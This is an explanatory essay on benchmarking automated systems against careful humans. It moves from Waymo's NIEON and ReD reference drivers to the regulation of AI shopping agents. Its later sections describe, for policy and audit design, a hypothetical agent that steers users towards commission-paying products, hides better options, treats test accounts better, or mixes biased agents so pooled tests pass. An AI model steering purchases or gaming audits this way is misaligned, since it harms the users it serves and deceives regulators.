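The driverless taxi company Waymo built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents someone who is sober and already looking at the danger when it appears. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe it as a consistently attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population".

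NIEON differs from the UN's Model 1 mainly in its response time, which depends on how the situation develops. Waymo researchers fitted a statistical model to the responses of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes, using only drivers whose eyes were on the road when the conflict began. The model starts from the moment another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and predicts how long an attentive driver would take to respond. A separate model determines how the driver brakes or swerves. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 survey, calls NIEON a pioneering reference driver model for including swerving as well as braking.

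To test it, Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs taxis. They put a simulated Waymo car in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, and found 16 cases in which the car still faced an emergency. They then simulated the same emergencies with NIEON in control.

| | Waymo car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
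| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The paper also reports that the Waymo car had the lower injury risk in every case, so it must have prevented the same ten collisions as NIEON and two others. Those two cases are very little evidence that it prevents more collisions than NIEON. Even if each driver were equally likely to be the only one to avoid a collision, it would be the Waymo car in both cases a quarter of the time.

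The test covers only the last few seconds. NIEON took over at the speed and position that the Waymo car had chosen, which isolates one skill by holding everything before it constant. The results therefore do not show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier and avoided the emergency. Having people choose from a shortlist that the agent prepared has the same limitation, because their choices do not show whether the shortlist itself was bad.

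In 2026, Waymo introduced a successor, Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a careful, competent human benchmark and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid collisions.

### Matching human crash rates to the same roads

Evaluators use reference drivers in simulated emergencies. Once a fleet has driven enough miles, they can also compare its actual crash rate with that of human drivers, if both drove in similar places. Waymo's later studies make the locations comparable by limiting the human data to the areas and types of road its cars use, and weighting that data by how much the cars drive in each area.

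Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving in the centre, so their overall rate is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. A fleet of driverless taxis does 70% of its driving in the centre and has a rate of 2.0. People with the same mix of driving would have a rate of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. The taxis' rate is therefore about 35% lower than people's on matched roads, even though it is 25% higher than people's overall rate. A shopping agent needs the same correction if its users mostly send it to buy things that are hard to choose.

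The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed results for 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They show 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which used data provided by Waymo, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

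These reductions are far too large for small errors in the matching to explain, but they compare the cars with drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, so they do not directly show how the cars compare with careful drivers. Removing careless drivers from the data is hard. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which drivers who were not using their phones were more likely to be doing something else distracting, so subtracting the risk of phone use would make the remaining drivers look more careful than they are.

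People also do not report every crash. In Waymo's published data, 41% of reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and the company says it cannot reliably estimate how often human drivers have such minor collisions. Fatal and serious crashes are much better recorded but much rarer.

| Benchmark | Human reference | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157's models | A careful driver's braking in an emergency | Whether the model brakes as careful people do |
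| Britain's draft principles | A careful driver's general behaviour | How often a vehicle may fall short |
| NIEON | An always-attentive driver's response | Whether a person would have avoided the emergency |
| Matched crash rates | The average driver on similar roads | Whether a careful driver would do better still |

### When developers build their own benchmark

Waymo chose the reference driver, fitted it, ran the comparison and reported that its own cars did better. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that the company also sets how strict the test is by choosing NIEON's response time, which is similar to choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. In the cut-in example above, each extra tenth of a second shrinks the gap by another metre, so a small change in response time can decide whether a collision counts against the car.

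*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint behind the successor, ReD, discloses similar ties. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, Waymo paid Delft for part of the research, and patent applications may cover some of the techniques.

There are still reasons to accept benchmarks like these. Developers have the data and the expertise, and Waymo has published its methods in enough detail for others to criticise them. Waymo (2022) also said that the NIEON study was meant to demonstrate a method, not to set exact specifications. Official benchmarks are not necessarily good, since the driver modelled in a UN regulation crashed in three emergencies that ordinary young Americans survived. Who wrote a benchmark matters less than whether it was fixed before the comparison and whether somebody independent has tested it against people, as Olleja and colleagues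 did for the UN models.

The next international rules may give manufacturers more freedom. A broader UN regulation on automated driving will come into force in early 2027 if governments adopt it, according to the Department for Transport. It requires automated driving to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, using a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and would not presume that any approach is better. This avoids writing another flawed model into law, but two manufacturers could meet the standard using different references, so regulators would have to judge each reference as well as each car.

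### What binds an agent that shops

No law defines a competent and careful shopper for software. The duty that comes closest is the duty of loyalty, which requires a lawyer, trustee or human agent to put the client's interests first. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, review whether this duty or other rules apply to AI agents, mainly in the United States. The table shows the position in August 2026:

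| Rule | Status | Effect on hidden steering |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | In force; the AI cases reviewed concern false marketing claims | Might cover steering as an unfair practice, but untested |
| US guidelines on endorsements | In force | Should require disclosure of commissions; unclear how regulators would apply them to agents |
| EU AI Act and US state AI laws | Varied; Colorado replaced its broad law in May 2026 before it took effect | Mostly aimed at listed high-risk uses, so ordinary shopping may fall outside |
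| EU Digital Markets Act | In force for designated large platforms | Bans platforms from favouring their own products |
| Agency law | In force for human and corporate agents | Probably creates no duty of loyalty for AI developers |
| AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft by US Senator Mark Warner, June 2026 | Would ban agents from benefiting at the user's expense |
| Duty of loyalty for AI companies | Proposal | Would ban steering that materially harms the user |

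Agency law already governs people who buy and negotiate for others, but it treats software as a tool of the person who uses it, so the software cannot owe a duty. The company behind the software probably doesn't owe one either, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and Maya does not control the company. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that agency law can serve as a template, but that legislators or regulators would have to impose the duty.

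Under their proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user. They could use data from a task only for that task, unless the user consented to other uses. They would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only within the task the user delegated, and would start in sectors such as finance and healthcare, where professionals already owe similar duties.

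The Warner draft would also set up a register of trusted agent providers and direct the US standards agency to develop ways to verify who runs an agent and what its user authorised. The draft does not require providers to adopt the resulting standard, but Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend making adoption a condition of registration.

Even a perfectly enforced duty of loyalty would require an agent to serve Maya's interests, not to buy what she would have bought. Serving her interests is closer to the delegated or competent choice, so an evaluator who relies on such a duty to assume that alpha is 1 has to use one of those choices as the human reference.

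### Who pays when three parties share the work

Suppose Maya's agent buys the $140 headphones when the $90 earbuds would have suited her better. Maya wrote the instructions, one company provides the shopping service, and another developed the language model. The provider may say the model is biased towards expensive products. The developer may blame the provider's prompt, and both may point out that Maya allowed the agent to spend up to $150.

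If a court divides responsibility between the developer and the provider, the one able to prevent the loss may not have enough reason to do so. Suppose the developer could remove the bias for $20 per user who would otherwise lose $50. If it expects to pay 30% of the damages, or $15, it saves money by leaving the bias in place. The provider would pay the other $35 but may be unable to change the model.

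The case for liability is that contracts can solve this problem. If the law makes the provider pay the full $50, the provider can offer the developer between $20 and $50 to fix the model, or it can switch to a better model. The injured user then needs to identify only one company, and the companies can work out how to divide the loss. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on both developers and providers, according to what each controls. They cite US pension law, which imposes duties on a company only to the extent that it performs certain functions.

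Driving law shows that a company can be made responsible for an automated vehicle before it goes on the road. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer that applies for approval is responsible for the vehicle's overall safety throughout the system's life. Britain's draft principles also make a regulated body responsible for each authorised vehicle.

The objections are mostly about evidence. Contracts can shift a loss only if someone has noticed it and can trace its cause. A shop usually cannot tell an agent from its user, because the agent logs in with the user's credentials. There may therefore be no record of which company's software made the purchase. The provider may not know whether a bad choice came from the model, the prompt or the shop's page. An overpayment of $50 is also rarely worth a lawsuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who favour a legal duty, agree that private lawsuits alone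 would not be enough.

Liability is therefore more likely to improve agents' conduct when losses are large and obvious, such as an unauthorised $5,000 payment, than when many users each lose a little. Naming one responsible company settles who should pay, but it does not help users discover that they have a claim.

### What enforcement has to achieve

The law can add a penalty to the earlier condition for profitable steering. If d is the chance that the law catches the steered purchase and F is the penalty, steering pays when

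g > q × V + d × F

In the earlier example, the gain from steering (g) was $2 and the expected loss of future business (q × V) was $1, so the expected penalty must exceed $1 to deter steering. If the penalty is only Maya's $50 loss, the provider must be caught for more than one steered purchase in 50. If only one in 1,000 is caught, the expected penalty is five cents, and the penalty would have to exceed $1,000. If a regulator examines the provider's whole record and has a 10% chance of catching it, a fine of just over $10 for every steered purchase would be enough.

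That calculation assumes that every steered purchase is equally likely to drive the user away. If occasional steering is harder to notice, as in the earlier table, a provider that would lose 4% of users per purchase by always steering profits most by steering 22% of purchases. An expected penalty of $1 per steered purchase would lower this share to 12%, and it would take a penalty of $2, equal to the whole gain, to lower it to zero. An evaluator can therefore assume that the agent always follows its user only if the law removes all the profit from steering, but a weaker penalty may be enough to keep alpha above one half.

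Regulators can run the earlier matched-product test on a larger scale to detect occasional steering that users would miss. An agent that steers 10% of its purchases will choose the commission-paying product 55% of the time. Detecting this takes about 620 pairs, for an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting an agent that steers 2% of its purchases takes about 15,400 pairs. Both tests are feasible with software, as long as the provider cannot recognise the test accounts and treat them better.

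Companies may also be able to pass a test without treating anybody fairly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who can see only a system's outputs. The regulator charges companies a fee to enter the market and lets them earn it back according to how their system performs. This scheme works perfectly if compliant companies expect a profit and non-compliant ones expect none. The paper proves that such a scheme exists only if every mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary.

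Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose an agent fails if it chooses the product that pays a commission at least 55% of the time, for either headphones or suitcases. A provider has two agents:

| | Headphones | Suitcases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 20% | Fails |
| Agent B | 20% | 80% | Fails |
| Each user gets A or B at random | 50% | 50% | Passes |

Every user has a biased agent, but the pooled results look unbiased. If a regulator banned every result that a mixture of failing agents could produce, the ban in this example would cover any agent whose two percentages add up to 55% or more. That includes an honest agent that chooses each product half the time, since its total is 100%. Testing both headphones and suitcases on each account and keeping each account's results separate would work better. The results would then show that the accounts whose agents steer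 on headphones don't steer on suitcases, a pattern that is very unlikely to arise by chance.

### Why policing visible conduct is not enough

Many consumer rules concern problems that somebody can see, such as false claims, missing labels and unauthorised charges. Hidden steering can occur without any of these. Maya's agent can find the earbuds, leave them off its shortlist and buy the over-ear pair. The product description is accurate, the price is within her limit and the receipt is correct, so the only evidence of steering is the earbuds, which she never saw.

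Punishing visible steering may lead a provider to steer users in less visible ways. Suppose a provider can earn the same $2 either by describing a sponsored product too favourably or by leaving out a better one. If the law imposes an expected penalty of $5 on only the first method, the provider will switch to the second. Complaints will fall and the provider will have a clean legal record, but users will lose as much as before, so the record is not evidence of loyalty to them.

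Disclosure has a similar weakness. Maya learns from it that commissions exist, but not whether one affected her purchase. Labels also made no significant difference in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments. Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose that companies report incidents such as financial damage or serious departures from a user's instructions, but a company can easily miss, or choose not to look for, losses that no user has noticed.

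To catch hidden steering, a rule has to cover the options the agent rejected. It could require providers to record the products each agent found, the instructions it received and the commission on each product, and to let an auditor rerun a random sample of purchases with the commissions removed or switched. If the agent then makes different choices, the commissions influenced it, whatever explanation it gives. The auditor doesn't need to know what Maya would have bought, because a loyal agent's choice should not depend on who pays its provider. The audit would miss biases unrelated to commissions, such as a general tendency to choose well-known brands. Finding those still requires data on human choices.
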